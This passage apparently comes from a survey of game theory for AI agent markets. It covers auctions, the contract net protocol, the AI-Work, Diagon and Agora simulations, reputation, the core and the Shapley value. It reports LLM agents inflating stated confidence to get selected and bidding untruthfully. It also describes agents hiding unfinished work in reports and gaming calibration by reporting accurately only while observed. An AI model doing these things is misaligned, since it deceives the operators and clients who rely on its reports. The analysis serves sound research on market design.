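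Even so, deferred acceptance worked better than leaving the agents to negotiate. A match is stable if no applicant and place would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting, compared with at most 60% when the agents talked in randomly assigned pairs. In a separate test by Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents tried to agree on how to divide five tasks and succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the small model and strict format they used both contributed to this result.

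Their auction went better, but it shows how easily an operator could miss dishonest reports. Two small Llama models each took part in 30 sealed VCG auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and otherwise bid anything from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. The item still went to the right bidder in all 60 auctions, because the closest rival valued it at only 65. An operator that checked only who won would have rated the two models equally honest, even though Llama 3.1 8B's bids could have sent the item to the wrong bidder if a rival had valued it closer to 90.

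The least honest agents were in a test of self-assessment. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each answered a question and stated their confidence, and the system used the two most confident agents. The agents ran on two small Qwen models and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the prompt rewarded being chosen, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could get into the top two by exaggerating, 95.8% did so.

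Penalising inaccurate confidence reduced the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration incurs little penalty but can still earn the full reward for being chosen. Suppose being chosen is worth 0.1 points. An agent that gets chosen by raising its reported confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 loses 0.2² = 0.04 points to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.06.

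Zhou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the reward for being chosen, charging each agent for the loss its selection causes the others, as VCG does, and keeping the penalty for inaccuracy. The system checks only a random sample of answers and scales up the payments to compensate. When agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8% of them crossed the cut-off under this rule, compared with 75.3% under the penalty alone. The tool seems to have also made agents better at exploiting the penalty-only rule, since fewer crossed the cut-off without it.

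The VCG charge probably contributed little. A simpler version without it let 2.1% cross, and it chose exactly the same agents as it would have under honest reporting 92.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% with the charge. Both versions require the operator to know how much an agent gains by being chosen. If being chosen also brings an agent's owner more customers next month, agents near the cut-off again have a reason to misreport.

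In all four studies, the agents' costs and rewards were numbers in a prompt, and the agents didn't have to report their hours for several tasks at once, as workers do in Nisan and Ronen's problem. A real agent also reports on behalf of an owner, who could write a false cost into its prompt. The owner gains nothing from this under VCG, but one who doesn't understand the rule may still tell a capable model to overstate its cost.

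## Simulated job markets in which AI agents bid for work

In most of those tests, agents gave a number and never had to do the job. In a working market, they would compete for one job after another, deliver the work and build a record that affects their next bid. Researchers have begun to simulate such markets with language models, using a procedure that is much older than the models.

### The contract net protocol

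Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed this procedure for networks of computers that share out the parts of a problem. A computer with a task to hand out is the task's *manager*, and the computer that does the task is its *contractor*. Any computer can be either, and many are both at once for different tasks. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
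2. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract.
4. The contractor does the task, perhaps handing parts of it to contractors of its own, and reports the result.

Smith's example was a simulated network that maps road traffic. A manager with plenty of computing power but no sensors announces that it needs readings from its area. Each sensor station sends the nearest manager a bid that lists its position and sensors, and the manager picks a set of stations that covers the area.

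This arrangement has no central allocator that could fail or become a bottleneck. A new computer can join by listening for announcements and bidding, and if a contractor breaks down, the manager announces the task again. But Smith's computers are unpaid and all work on the same problem, so a station has no reason to claim a sensor it doesn't have. It would have a reason if the contractors belonged to different owners and earned money from each job.

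### Three recent systems

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform called AI-Work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which agents hire one another. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) uses an auction to decide which model should handle each step of a hard question. All three follow Smith's pattern of announcement, bid and award, but differ in what a bid contains and who chooses the winner.

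| | AI-Work | Diagon | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders | 8 language models and 2 fixed strategies | 25 agents running on 5 small models | 2 models per test |
| A bid contains | A price | A sealed price and a written proposal | A confidence between 0 and 1 |
| How the winner is chosen | Formula combining reputation and price | Judgment of the agent that is buying | Corrected confidence minus cost |
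| Reputation | Quality of recent work, for each type of job | Share of agreed prices paid and received | None, but past accuracy corrects the stated confidence |
| Length | 100 rounds | 24 rounds | A separate auction for each step |

### AI-Work: reputation against price

In each round of AI-Work, an agent either bids for jobs or skips the round to train one of its skills. The platform scores each bid as follows:

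score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

If an agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids the client's full budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 must bid less than 54% of the budget to win, because (0.9 / 0.6)^(0.6 / 0.4) is about 1.84 and 1 / 1.84 is about 0.54. The platform adds random noise to imitate clients' tastes, then matches jobs to agents by deferred acceptance, with each agent getting at most three jobs per round.

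The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs.

| Agent | Market share | Earnings | Reputation (out of 5) | Winning bid as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | $727 | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | $703 | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | $494 | 3.36 | 73% |
| Specialist (fixed strategy) | 7.1% | $375 | 2.82 | 91% |
| Greedy (fixed strategy) | 5.2% | $284 | 3.33 | 80% |
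| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | $212 | 2.68 | 86% |

GPT-OSS-120B did best by bidding low, and won 93% of the time. Gemini spent 13% of its rounds on training and had the best reputation of the eight models, but it earned a third less than GPT-OSS-120B. Low bids may be less profitable in a real market. Agents in AI-Work pay nothing for computing, so even a low-paying job adds to their earnings, but a real agent could lose money on it.

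To find out which abilities help agents win work, Chiu and colleagues had a language model score the agents' written reasoning. Agents earned more when they judged their competitiveness accurately, attended to rivals and planned several rounds ahead. This might only mean that better models do all these things, so the researchers then added instructions for each ability to the agents' prompts. Instructions on self-assessment raised average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%, those on rivals from 11.0% to 14.0%, and those on planning from 11.1% to 13.9%. Agents with all three sets of instructions got 18% of the market, compared with 7.5% for agents with a standard prompt.

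Self-assessment therefore helps an agent compete, but it does not make the agent honest. An agent that knows its weaknesses can also hide them more easily, and the researchers warn that the same abilities could help agents manipulate a market.

Work can also become very concentrated, because an AI agent can do many jobs at once. When a good human freelancer is busy, the next client has to hire somebody else, but a top-rated agent with enough capacity can take every job it wins. In a separate simulation with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs were of one type. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could settle into different niches.

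The platform's rules affected bidding too. When it published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, and late in the simulation winning bids averaged 61% of the budget instead of 71%. Paying agents according to the quality of their work roughly doubled the benefit to clients, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. Both effects appeared in every version of the market the researchers tried. In the main experiments, however, the agents did no actual work, and a formula calculated their quality scores from their hidden skill.

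### Diagon: buyers that misjudge the work

Diagon's agents do real tasks, such as editing documents, analysing data and writing code. Each agent receives tasks from a simulated client but has to hire another agent to do them. It picks a contractor from sealed bids, weighing price, reputation and the proposed approach. The contractor gets at least half of its bid. The hiring agent then inspects the work and decides how much of the other half to pay, without seeing the work's score on the researchers' tests.

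Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. Each agent also keeps a note of its beliefs and strategy and revises it each round. Liu and colleagues analyse the tone of these notes and look for themes such as trust and exploitation.

Completed tasks passed the tests more often in this market than when each agent did its own tasks, and the value of the work minus its computing cost was 1.58 times as high per completed task. Wealth was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42. The comparison may somewhat overstate the market's advantage because the completed tasks were not a random sample. Buyers could reject every bid, and tasks that nobody wanted had to wait.

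Payment worked less well. Buyers recognised excellent work and complete failures, but for work that scored above 0 and below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Buyers also paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of tasks that scored 0.5 or more. Underpayment also damages the contractor's reputation, which records the share of its price that it received. A contractor can therefore lose future jobs because a buyer misjudged its work or wanted to keep the money.

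Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44). This could be because contractors prefer reliable buyers, or because rich agents can afford to pay in full. Prompts that told agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce underpayment.

Some changes to the rules had unwelcome effects. When agents could see which model family their trading partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved overall. Making competition harsher by replacing agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth.

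### Agora: confidence minus cost

Agora first splits a question into steps, usually with a language model as planner. It then asks each available model how confident it is that it can do a step, corrects the answer using the model's past accuracy, and computes

bid = p^γ − β × C

Here p is the corrected confidence and C is a cost between 0 and 1 that combines price and slowness. β sets how much cost matters, and γ, which is at most 1, can reduce the effect of differences between high confidence values. The highest bid wins.

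The correction, called *calibration*, uses questions with known answers. If a model gave 95% confidence on many similar questions but got 60% of them right, Agora treats its next 95% as 60%.

Suppose the agent in Asha's team auctions the data work to two other agents, with γ = 1 and β = 0.1:

| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Past accuracy at that confidence | 0.60 | 0.80 |
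| Cost C | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bid without calibration | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Bid with calibration | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |

Calibrating the agents' confidence makes the cheap agent lose an auction it would otherwise win. Overconfidence is a worse problem in an auction than when agents are chosen at random, because an auction selects the agent that claims the most.

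The models in the study were badly overconfident. Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to 2 for Grok 4.1, and from 18 to 10 for a version of Qwen3 that reads images. The next table compares the percentage of correct answers with and without calibration.

| Test | Single-model baseline | Auction without calibration | Auction with calibration |
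|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (maths with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five tests, the auction without calibration did worse than using one model for everything. The gains with calibration are less certain than they look. AIME has only 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. The MMLU-Pro figure comes from a version of Agora that learned from the correct answers as it went, and without them the score was 70.7. Splitting the questions into steps had already raised the score to 70.0, so the auction added little. The SPIQA result is more convincing, because one model was clearly better at finding the right figure and the other at reasoning about it, and the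 auction used both.

### Mistakes, exaggeration and misleading reports

An agent that says it is 95% sure it can do a data-processing job may sincerely believe this and be wrong, or it may know that its chances are nearer 60% and exaggerate to get the job. An agent can also misreport its work after winning the job. For example, it might find that one of ten files is missing, process the other nine and report that the work is done. A track record can correct mistaken confidence, and payment rules can discourage exaggeration, but a misleading report may go unnoticed unless somebody inspects the work.

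A single bid doesn't show whether an agent misjudged its ability or exaggerated it. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the reward for winning and checking whether the agent's stated confidence changes. The test of six self-assessing agents in the previous section did this, but none of the three market studies did.

| | Mistaken about its ability | Exaggerates to win | Misdescribes finished work |
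|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Work | Partly, by comparing the agent's reasoning with its results | No, because agents bid only a price | No, because the platform sees the quality directly |
| Diagon | Not separately | Not separately, although agents could exaggerate in their proposals | Partly, by comparing payments with hidden test scores |
| Agora | Yes | It can correct a constant exaggeration, but not tell it from a mistake | Only if something checks the answers |

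If agents were paid for winning jobs, they could easily get around Agora's correction. An agent could state modest, accurate confidence while Agora was collecting data on it, then claim 95% confidence on every job afterwards. Agora can update its correction later, but only when it gets feedback on which answers were right. Zhou and colleagues describe no payments to the winners, so their agents had nothing to gain from doing this.

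Misleading reports deserve more attention than these studies give them. An agent may leave the missing file out of its report without meaning to mislead, but the buyer still sees nine processed files and a report that mentions no problem. This is also the kind of partly successful work that Diagon's buyers judged worst. An operator could require every final report to list what the agent could not do, but an agent could still leave the list empty.

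### The claim that agents have no reason to overstate

Some designs from 2025 promise to remove exaggeration by penalising agents for taking work they can't do. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a market that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Agents register their skills, and the market favours those with matching skills, a good reputation and a light workload. The researchers write that agents "have no rational incentive to overstate their abilities". The argument rests on this formula:

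expected gain = chance of getting the task × reward − a × workload − b × missing skills

The last term is a problem because the market counts a skill as missing if it is absent from the agent's record, and the agent writes the first version of that record itself. Suppose a task pays €10 and needs three skills, of which an idle agent has one, and b is €1. With an honest record, the agent has a 10% chance of getting the task, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −€1, and it doesn't bid. If it falsely claims the other two skills in that first version, its chance might rise to 20% and the penalty disappears, so its expected gain becomes €2.

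The market may still punish the agent later. After each task, it moves the agent's reputation and recorded skills towards the quality of the work:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × score for the task

Suppose an agent that normally scores 0.8 has a reputation of 0.8 and then fails a task completely. If λ is 0.9, its reputation falls by 0.08, then recovers by a tenth of the remaining gap with each later task. The total loss over all those tasks is 0.8 whatever the value of λ, but a high λ spreads it over more tasks. With λ at 0.9, an agent that leaves after three more tasks has incurred only 27% of the total loss.

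Honesty is therefore the best policy only if somebody scores the finished work accurately, the agent stays long enough to lose work because of a bad score, and it can't return under a new name. The lost work must also be worth more than the reward for the job it got by lying. These conditions could hold in a company's internal system, but they are much harder to guarantee in an open market, which this design is meant for.

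The simulation by Qi and colleagues can't show how a job market would handle agents that lie about their skills. The success rate rose from 80% to 94% over 50 rounds with 20 agents, but the simulator calculated each agent's chance of success from its recorded skills, so registering a false skill would have made an agent better at the task. The agents' reputations also differed little. All of them started at 0.5 and finished between 0.43 and 0.56, so a liar would have had little to lose.

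### Newcomers and false reputations

An agent needs a reputation to win jobs and needs jobs to earn a reputation. How badly this hurts newcomers depends largely on the score they start with. AI-Work gives them the typical score of agents doing that type of job. If this is 0.6, a newcomer has to bid below 54% of the budget to beat an agent at 0.9 that bids the full budget, as in the earlier example. In the baseline simulation, the platform averages the starting score with the result of the first job, so one perfect job raises the newcomer to 0.8. It can then win with bids of up to about 84%, which makes the low bid on the first job an investment.

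A generous starting score also helps cheats. Any agent whose reputation has fallen below 0.6 would do better to register again under a new name. Lowering the starting score to 0.3 makes this less attractive, but an honest newcomer would then have to bid below 19% of the budget. With a starting score of zero, a newcomer could win only through random noise, however low its bid, because the formula multiplies reputation by the price term. If agents can register new names for free, the platform can't punish returning cheats without also punishing honest newcomers.

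One response is to occasionally give work to unknown agents. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether to do a task itself or pay another agent, and 10% of the time it picks a contractor at random. The researchers report that this random choice raised cost savings from 1.9% to 20.3%. The evidence is thin because the run without random choices had only 35 tasks of two types, while the run with them had 240 tasks of four types. The researchers also report savings of up to 344% on single tasks, which is impossible if savings are measured as a share of the original cost.

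Random choice also helps each newcomer only a little. With 30 contractors, a newcomer gets a random job once in 300 tasks on average. Someone who added 30 copies of one agent to this pool would get about half of the random jobs. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that hostile agents might exploit random choice, and that their model assumes contractors report their abilities honestly.

Where tests exist, they are a better way for new agents to enter the market. In AI-Work, an agent that trains, or whose bid fails, takes a benchmark test that updates its reputation, so it can build a reputation before anybody hires it. The operator has to keep the questions secret and change them often, or agents will learn the test instead of the job. Separate reputations for each type of job also help, because a newcomer can start in a niche where nobody has a long record. Limiting how many jobs one agent can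 hold at once leaves some work for the others.

Established agents can game their reputations too. An agent could do many small jobs well and then cheat on a large one. Weighting each score by the job's value would make this harder. An agent's owner could also replace a costly model with a cheap one after earning good scores. AI-Work reduces the weight of old results by 15% with each new one, so the score would soon fall, but some clients would pay for bad work first.

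Two agents with the same owner could also hire each other, pay in full and earn excellent records without doing anything useful. This would be hard to spot in a market like Diagon, where agents often traded in both directions with the same partner, far more than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents seek out partners they trust, but sham trades would produce the same pattern. A platform could give less weight to ratings between agents that mostly trade with each other, but this would also penalise honest pairs that work well together.

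Platforms could stop relying on agents' reputations when a computer can check the work easily and completely, as with code that has a thorough set of tests. Chiu and colleagues expect that agents would then compete on price alone, which would push prices down further. Newcomers would have an equal chance, but they might earn very little.

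## Keeping a team together: the core and the Shapley value

A team that wins a job still has to divide the money. In the 7-hour assignment, an equal three-way split of the fee would give Asha and the agent's owner a reason to leave Ben out and split it between themselves. Game theorists analyse such situations as *coalition games*, which consist of a set N of players, here the workers, and a number v(S) for every coalition S, which is what its members could earn on their own. The members can divide that money however they like.

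Write xᵢ for worker i's share. A division is in the *core* if it meets two conditions:

- All the shares add up to v(N), which is what the whole team earns.
- For every coalition S, the members' shares add up to at least v(S).

If a coalition's shares add up to less than v(S), its members could leave and all earn more.

The *Shapley value* is based on what each worker adds. Imagine that the workers join the team one at a time, and credit each of them with the rise in earnings when they arrive. A worker's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all n! orders in which n workers could join:

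φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(workers before i, plus i) − v(workers before i)]

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the core as a prediction of what people will accept when they can form groups freely, and the Shapley value as a recommendation that those who contribute more get more. An operator has reason to care about both because they can differ greatly.

An AI agent's share normally goes to its owner, so in the examples below it is income for a person or company. If the operator owns the agent, a bigger share for the agent means the operator keeps more of the fee.

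### One agent and two possible checkers

Suppose the agent drafts reports, and a client pays for them only if a person has checked them. Asha and Ben are equally good at checking, and one checker is enough. The agent and either checker together earn €60 a day after covering the cost of everybody's time. All three together also earn €60, and no other coalition earns anything.

| Order of joining | AI agent adds | Asha adds | Ben adds |
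|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Asha, Ben | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Agent, Ben, Asha | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Asha, agent, Ben | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Asha, Ben, agent | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, agent, Asha | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Asha, agent | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The core gives a very different answer, because the only division in it gives all €60 to the agent's owner. If Asha got €10, the owner and Ben would have €50 between them, but they could earn €60 without her. The same reasoning rules out any positive share for Asha or Ben.

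If the money were first divided by the Shapley value, the owner could then offer Ben €15 to work without Asha, and keep €45. Asha would respond by offering to check for €14, Ben for €13, and so on until neither earned anything beyond the cost of their time.

Checking is as necessary as drafting here, but either of two people can check, while only one agent can draft. The core therefore favours the agent and gives the replaceable people nothing. Working harder would help Asha only if it made her harder to replace. If the team could earn €70 with her and still only €60 with Ben, she could get up to €10. If instead two companies offered equally good agents and Asha were the only qualified checker, the core would give her the whole €60.

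Ben gets nothing in the core, even though his presence is valuable to the owner. Without him, every split of the €60 between Asha and the owner would be in the core, so his willingness to work brings her share down to zero. Shapley and Shubik, in *The Assignment Game I* (1971), found the same oddity in a classic example of a horse market. Five horses are sold at a price between $21 and $21.50. The buyer willing to pay the sixth-highest price gets no horse and no profit, but if he left, the price could fall to $20.

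Shapley and Shubik also object that the core ignores what a group could prevent. Asha and Ben earn nothing without the agent, but if both refuse to check, the owner earns nothing either. If Asha and Ben agree to bargain as one, every split between the pair and the owner is in the core, and the Shapley value gives the pair €30 in total instead of €20. This example appears with different numbers in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005), which calls such an agreement collusion and treats it as a manipulation to prevent. A trade union would call it collective bargaining. Drivers who log off together to raise fares are using the same power.

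### Why these shares and no others

Lloyd Shapley derived his value in 1953 from conditions that a fair division should meet. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, use a version with four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to everything the team earns.
- **Symmetry:** two workers who would add the same amount to any coalition get the same share.
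- **Null player:** a worker who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** a worker's share of the earnings from two separate jobs is the sum of their shares from each job.

No other rule satisfies all four. For the team with two checkers, the axioms give €40, €10 and €10 without averaging over orders. Consider three simpler jobs, each worth €60. Job A needs the agent and Asha, job B needs the agent and Ben, and job C needs all three. By the first three axioms, job A pays the agent and Asha €30 each, job B pays the agent and Ben €30 each, and job C pays all three €20 each.

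The agent and one checker could earn €60 from the original job and job C combined, and all three workers could earn €120. Each coalition could earn just as much from jobs A and B combined. By additivity, each worker's share of the original job plus their €20 from job C must therefore equal their pay from A and B, which is €60 for the agent and €30 for each checker. Subtracting the €20 leaves €40 for the agent and €10 for each checker.

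An operator might reasonably reject some of these axioms. Many decent managers make up for a bad deal on one job with a better deal on the next, but additivity rules this out. Under symmetry, two people who add the same amount to earnings get the same share, even if one of them hates the work. The operator can include that burden by subtracting it from v(S), but then it needs honest reports of how burdensome the work is.

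### A team with no stable division

Sometimes no division is stable. Suppose any two of the three workers could earn €60 and all three together could earn €72. A division in the core would have to satisfy three conditions:

- Asha's share + Ben's share ≥ 60
- Asha's share + the agent's share ≥ 60
- Ben's share + the agent's share ≥ 60

Each share appears twice, so adding the three lines shows that twice the total must be at least €180, which means the total must be at least €90. The team has only €72, so the core is empty.

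The Shapley value gives each of the three €24, because their contributions are symmetric. But Asha and Ben could leave and take €30 each. That would leave the agent's owner with nothing, so the owner could offer Ben €35 and keep €25. Asha could then offer the owner €30. Whichever pair forms, the one left out can make one of its members a better offer. Any pair also earns €12 less than the three would together.

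The *Bondareva-Shapley theorem* identifies exactly which games have a core. Give every coalition a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, chosen so that for each worker, the weights of all the coalitions that include them add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if every such set of weights satisfies

sum over all coalitions of w(S) × v(S) ≤ v(N)

Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as fractions of a worker's time. If each pair works together for half the day, everybody has a full day's work, and the three pairs earn 3 × ½ × 60 = €90. The full team earns less than that, so by the theorem no division of its earnings is stable.

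Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a division is in the core, each v(S) is at most the sum of the shares of the members of S. If we multiply each of these inequalities by w(S) and add them up over all coalitions, each worker's share appears with a total weight of 1. The right-hand side is then the sum of all the shares, which is v(N), so the weighted sum of the v(S) is at most v(N). The other half, that a core division exists whenever the condition holds, follows from the theory of linear programming. Olga Bondareva published the theorem in 1963 and Shapley in 1967.

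An operator who wants to keep this team together could increase what the three produce as a group by at least €18 a day, or make leaving more expensive. Yokoo and colleagues describe a relaxed version of the core in which each coalition's shares may fall short of v(S) by up to an amount ε. The smallest ε that allows any division gives the *least core*, which always exists. Here that ε is €12. If leaving costs a pair at least €12, an equal split is stable, because the pair already gets €48 and would get at most €60 − €12 = €48 by leaving. In the team with two possible checkers, a leaving cost of €10 would be enough to make the Shapley value stable.

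Some barriers to leaving a team are natural, such as the time needed to find a new client. Others, such as a contract that forbids former staff to work for the client, hold the team together by making its members' alternatives worse. The formula treats both the same way, so an allocator told to keep the team stable could recommend such a contract.

The core and the Shapley value agree in *convex games*, where a worker adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. For coalitions S and T that don't include worker i, with every member of S also in T, the condition is

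v(S plus i) − v(S) ≤ v(T plus i) − v(T)

Convex games always have a core, and the Shapley value is in it. If workers join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what they add, the resulting division is in the core. Each member of any coalition S joins a group that includes all the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps others too. By convexity, the member adds at least as much to that group as they would have added to the earlier members of S alone. Those smaller amounts add up to v(S), so the coalition receives at least v(S) and has no reason to leave. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and an average of core divisions is also in the core.

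If each pair in the example could earn at most €36, the game would be convex, because the third worker would add at least as much as the second. The game with two checkers is not convex, because Ben adds €60 when he joins the agent alone but nothing once Asha is there. In general, a team is easier to hold together fairly when its workers complement one another than when they can replace one another.

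### When market prices settle the shares

In an *assignment game*, players from two sides of a market, such as buyers and sellers, form pairs. Shapley and Shubik proved that these games always have a core, which corresponds exactly to the prices at which supply meets demand. Their example was a housing market, but the result also applies to clients who each need one worker and workers who can each take one job. The table shows the profit each pair could make after the worker's costs.

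| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | €60 | €40 |
| Client 2 | €50 | €20 |

Client 1 and Asha are the most profitable pair, but matching them leaves client 2 with Ben, for a total of €80. Matching client 1 with Ben and client 2 with Asha gives a total of €90.

Write uᵢ for client i's profit and vⱼ for worker j's. Shapley and Shubik showed that the core consists of the solutions to this linear programming problem:

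minimise the sum of all uᵢ and vⱼ, with uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ the profit of pair (i, j) for every pair, and no negative profits

The constraints ensure that no client and worker could both do better by pairing up. Suppose Asha's pay gives her a profit of €35 and Ben's gives him €10. Client 1 would make €25 with Asha and €30 with Ben, so it hires Ben. Client 2 would make €15 with Asha and €10 with Ben, so it hires Asha. The clients reach the €90 assignment just by comparing prices.

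Other prices work as well, provided Asha's profit is €20 to €30 higher than Ben's. The prices that are best for both workers give Asha a profit of €50 and Ben €30, which is also what truthful VCG payments would give them. The prices that are best for both clients give Asha €20 and Ben nothing. *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market* mentions a 1981 proposal to treat the midpoint between these two extremes as the "fair" division, which here gives Asha €35 and Ben €15.

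Vazirani (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*, points out that an arbitrarily chosen core division guarantees individual players nothing, because a player alone can make no profit. He therefore looks for criteria for choosing a good one. Such criteria could help Ben in this market, but not in the team with two checkers, because the core there contains only one division. That team is also an assignment game, with one agent on one side and two checkers on the other.

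In the model, each client wants one worker and each worker takes one job. This may describe a freelance checker on a busy day, but it is a poor description of an AI agent that can do hundreds of jobs at once. The team in which any two workers could earn €60 doesn't fit the model either, because it isn't divided into clients and workers, which is why its core could be empty.

### One owner behind two agents

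So far everybody has known who the players are. Suppose Asha and an AI agent earn €60 together, but nothing if either works alone. The Shapley value gives each of them €30. The agent's owner then registers its drafting and data functions as two separate agents and says that the job needs both. There now seem to be three essential workers, so each gets €20. The owner collects €40, and Asha loses a third of her income even though the work hasn't changed.

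Yokoo and colleagues call this a *false-name manipulation*. They proved that no rule can do all of the following:

1. Divide everything the team earns.
2. Pay workers equally if they add the same amount to every coalition.
3. Leave nobody with a reason to use false names.

This example is the whole proof. The first two conditions require that two essential workers get €30 each and that three get €20 each, so the owner gets €40 instead of €30 by appearing as two workers.

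With k names, the owner's share is 60 × k/(k + 1), which is €45 for three names and €54 for nine. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the same trick among sellers of training data and gives a general formula. If one of n essential players splits into k names, that player's total share is multiplied by nk/(n + k − 1).

A fee for each extra name would limit the splitting. In Asha's case, the second name brings the owner €10, the third €5 and the fourth €3, so with a fee of €4 the owner would stop at three names. But an owner who really runs several different agents would also have to pay the fee.

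Another option is not to divide all the money. The *Banzhaf value* averages what a worker adds over all coalitions of the others, with equal weight for each coalition. With two essential workers, each gets €30, and with three, each gets €15, so the owner gets €30 either way, whether from one worker or two. But the three payments total only €45, and somebody has to decide what happens to the remaining €15.

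Yokoo and colleagues also consider paying for skills instead of names. If the job needs drafting, data work and checking, each skill earns €20, whoever provides it. The owner then has no reason to split the agent, but only because the owner already gets the €40 that splitting would have brought. Asha is no better off than if the owner had split it.

Paying for skills also gives workers a reason to hide some of them. Suppose the agent only drafts, and Asha knows two methods of checking, either of which is enough. As with the workers in the first example, the Shapley values are €40 for drafting and €10 for each method, so Asha gets €20. If she mentions only one method, drafting and checking look equally essential, and she gets €30.

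Ohta and colleagues designed a variant of the Shapley value to prevent this. It fixes the shares as if every possible skill were present, then divides the actual earnings in the same proportions. If Asha admits to only one method, the proportions are 40 to 10, so she gets €12 instead of €20 and no longer has a reason to hide the other method. But a checker who really does know only one method also gets €12, even though the job can't be done without that person.

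These designs assume that nobody can claim a skill they lack, because the team would find out when it needed the skill. Markets for AI agents can't rely on this if buyers are poor judges of the work.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping identities that seem to belong together and paying each group as one player. In their tests on artificial data, sellers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names received 1.74 times what they would have been paid for submitting honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times under the grouped version. Similarity helps to catch copies, but a drafting agent and a data agent with the same owner may have nothing visible in common. A platform needs evidence of ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks, to catch that kind of split. For AI agents, the simplest rule may be to require every agent's owner to register and to count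 each owner once. This would also remove the owner's incentive to split in Asha's case, though two owners could still pretend to be three by inventing a company.

### The "Internet of Agentic AI"

*Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents from different organisations form a coalition for each task. Each organisation is a node in a network and may host several agents. When a task starts at a node, that node searches its neighbours, then their neighbours, for agents that together have all the necessary capabilities. It then picks the coalition that takes the least effort among those that could do the task and cover their costs.

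In their example, a patient arrives at a clinic with handwritten forms and X-ray images. The clinic's agents read the forms, and agents elsewhere interpret the images, suggest a diagnosis, check the insurance and explain the plan to the patient. Yang and Zhu simulated a network of 40 nodes with random capabilities. In one run, the search found three nodes that could together do all five steps, with a reward of 8.25 units and total costs of 4.51, leaving a surplus of 3.74. The rewards go to the nodes, which are the organisations that host the agents. The patient and the organisations' staff are not players in the game.

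The design's stability condition compares what a node gets by staying with what it would get by leaving:

reward − cost of effort − cost of communication ≥ value of leaving

Yang and Zhu assume there is only one task at a time and defer simultaneous tasks to future work, so they set the value of leaving to zero. The condition then only requires every node to cover its costs. They call this incentive compatibility, but it concerns whether nodes stay and wouldn't stop a node from overstating its costs.

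The core is stricter than Yang and Zhu's test, even with a single task. In the team with two checkers, nobody can earn anything alone, so zero is the correct value of leaving for each member. An equal split of €20 each would therefore pass the test, but it is outside the core because the agent's owner and Ben could leave together, do the same job without Asha and share €60 instead of €40.

Among the three nodes in the simulation, the two conditions coincide because no two of those nodes have all five capabilities. They can differ once the other 37 nodes are considered. Suppose the node that checks insurance gets 3 of the 3.74 units of surplus and the other two share the rest. Everybody covers their costs, so the coalition passes. But if a nearby node could check insurance at a slightly higher cost, the other two would do much better by switching to that node.

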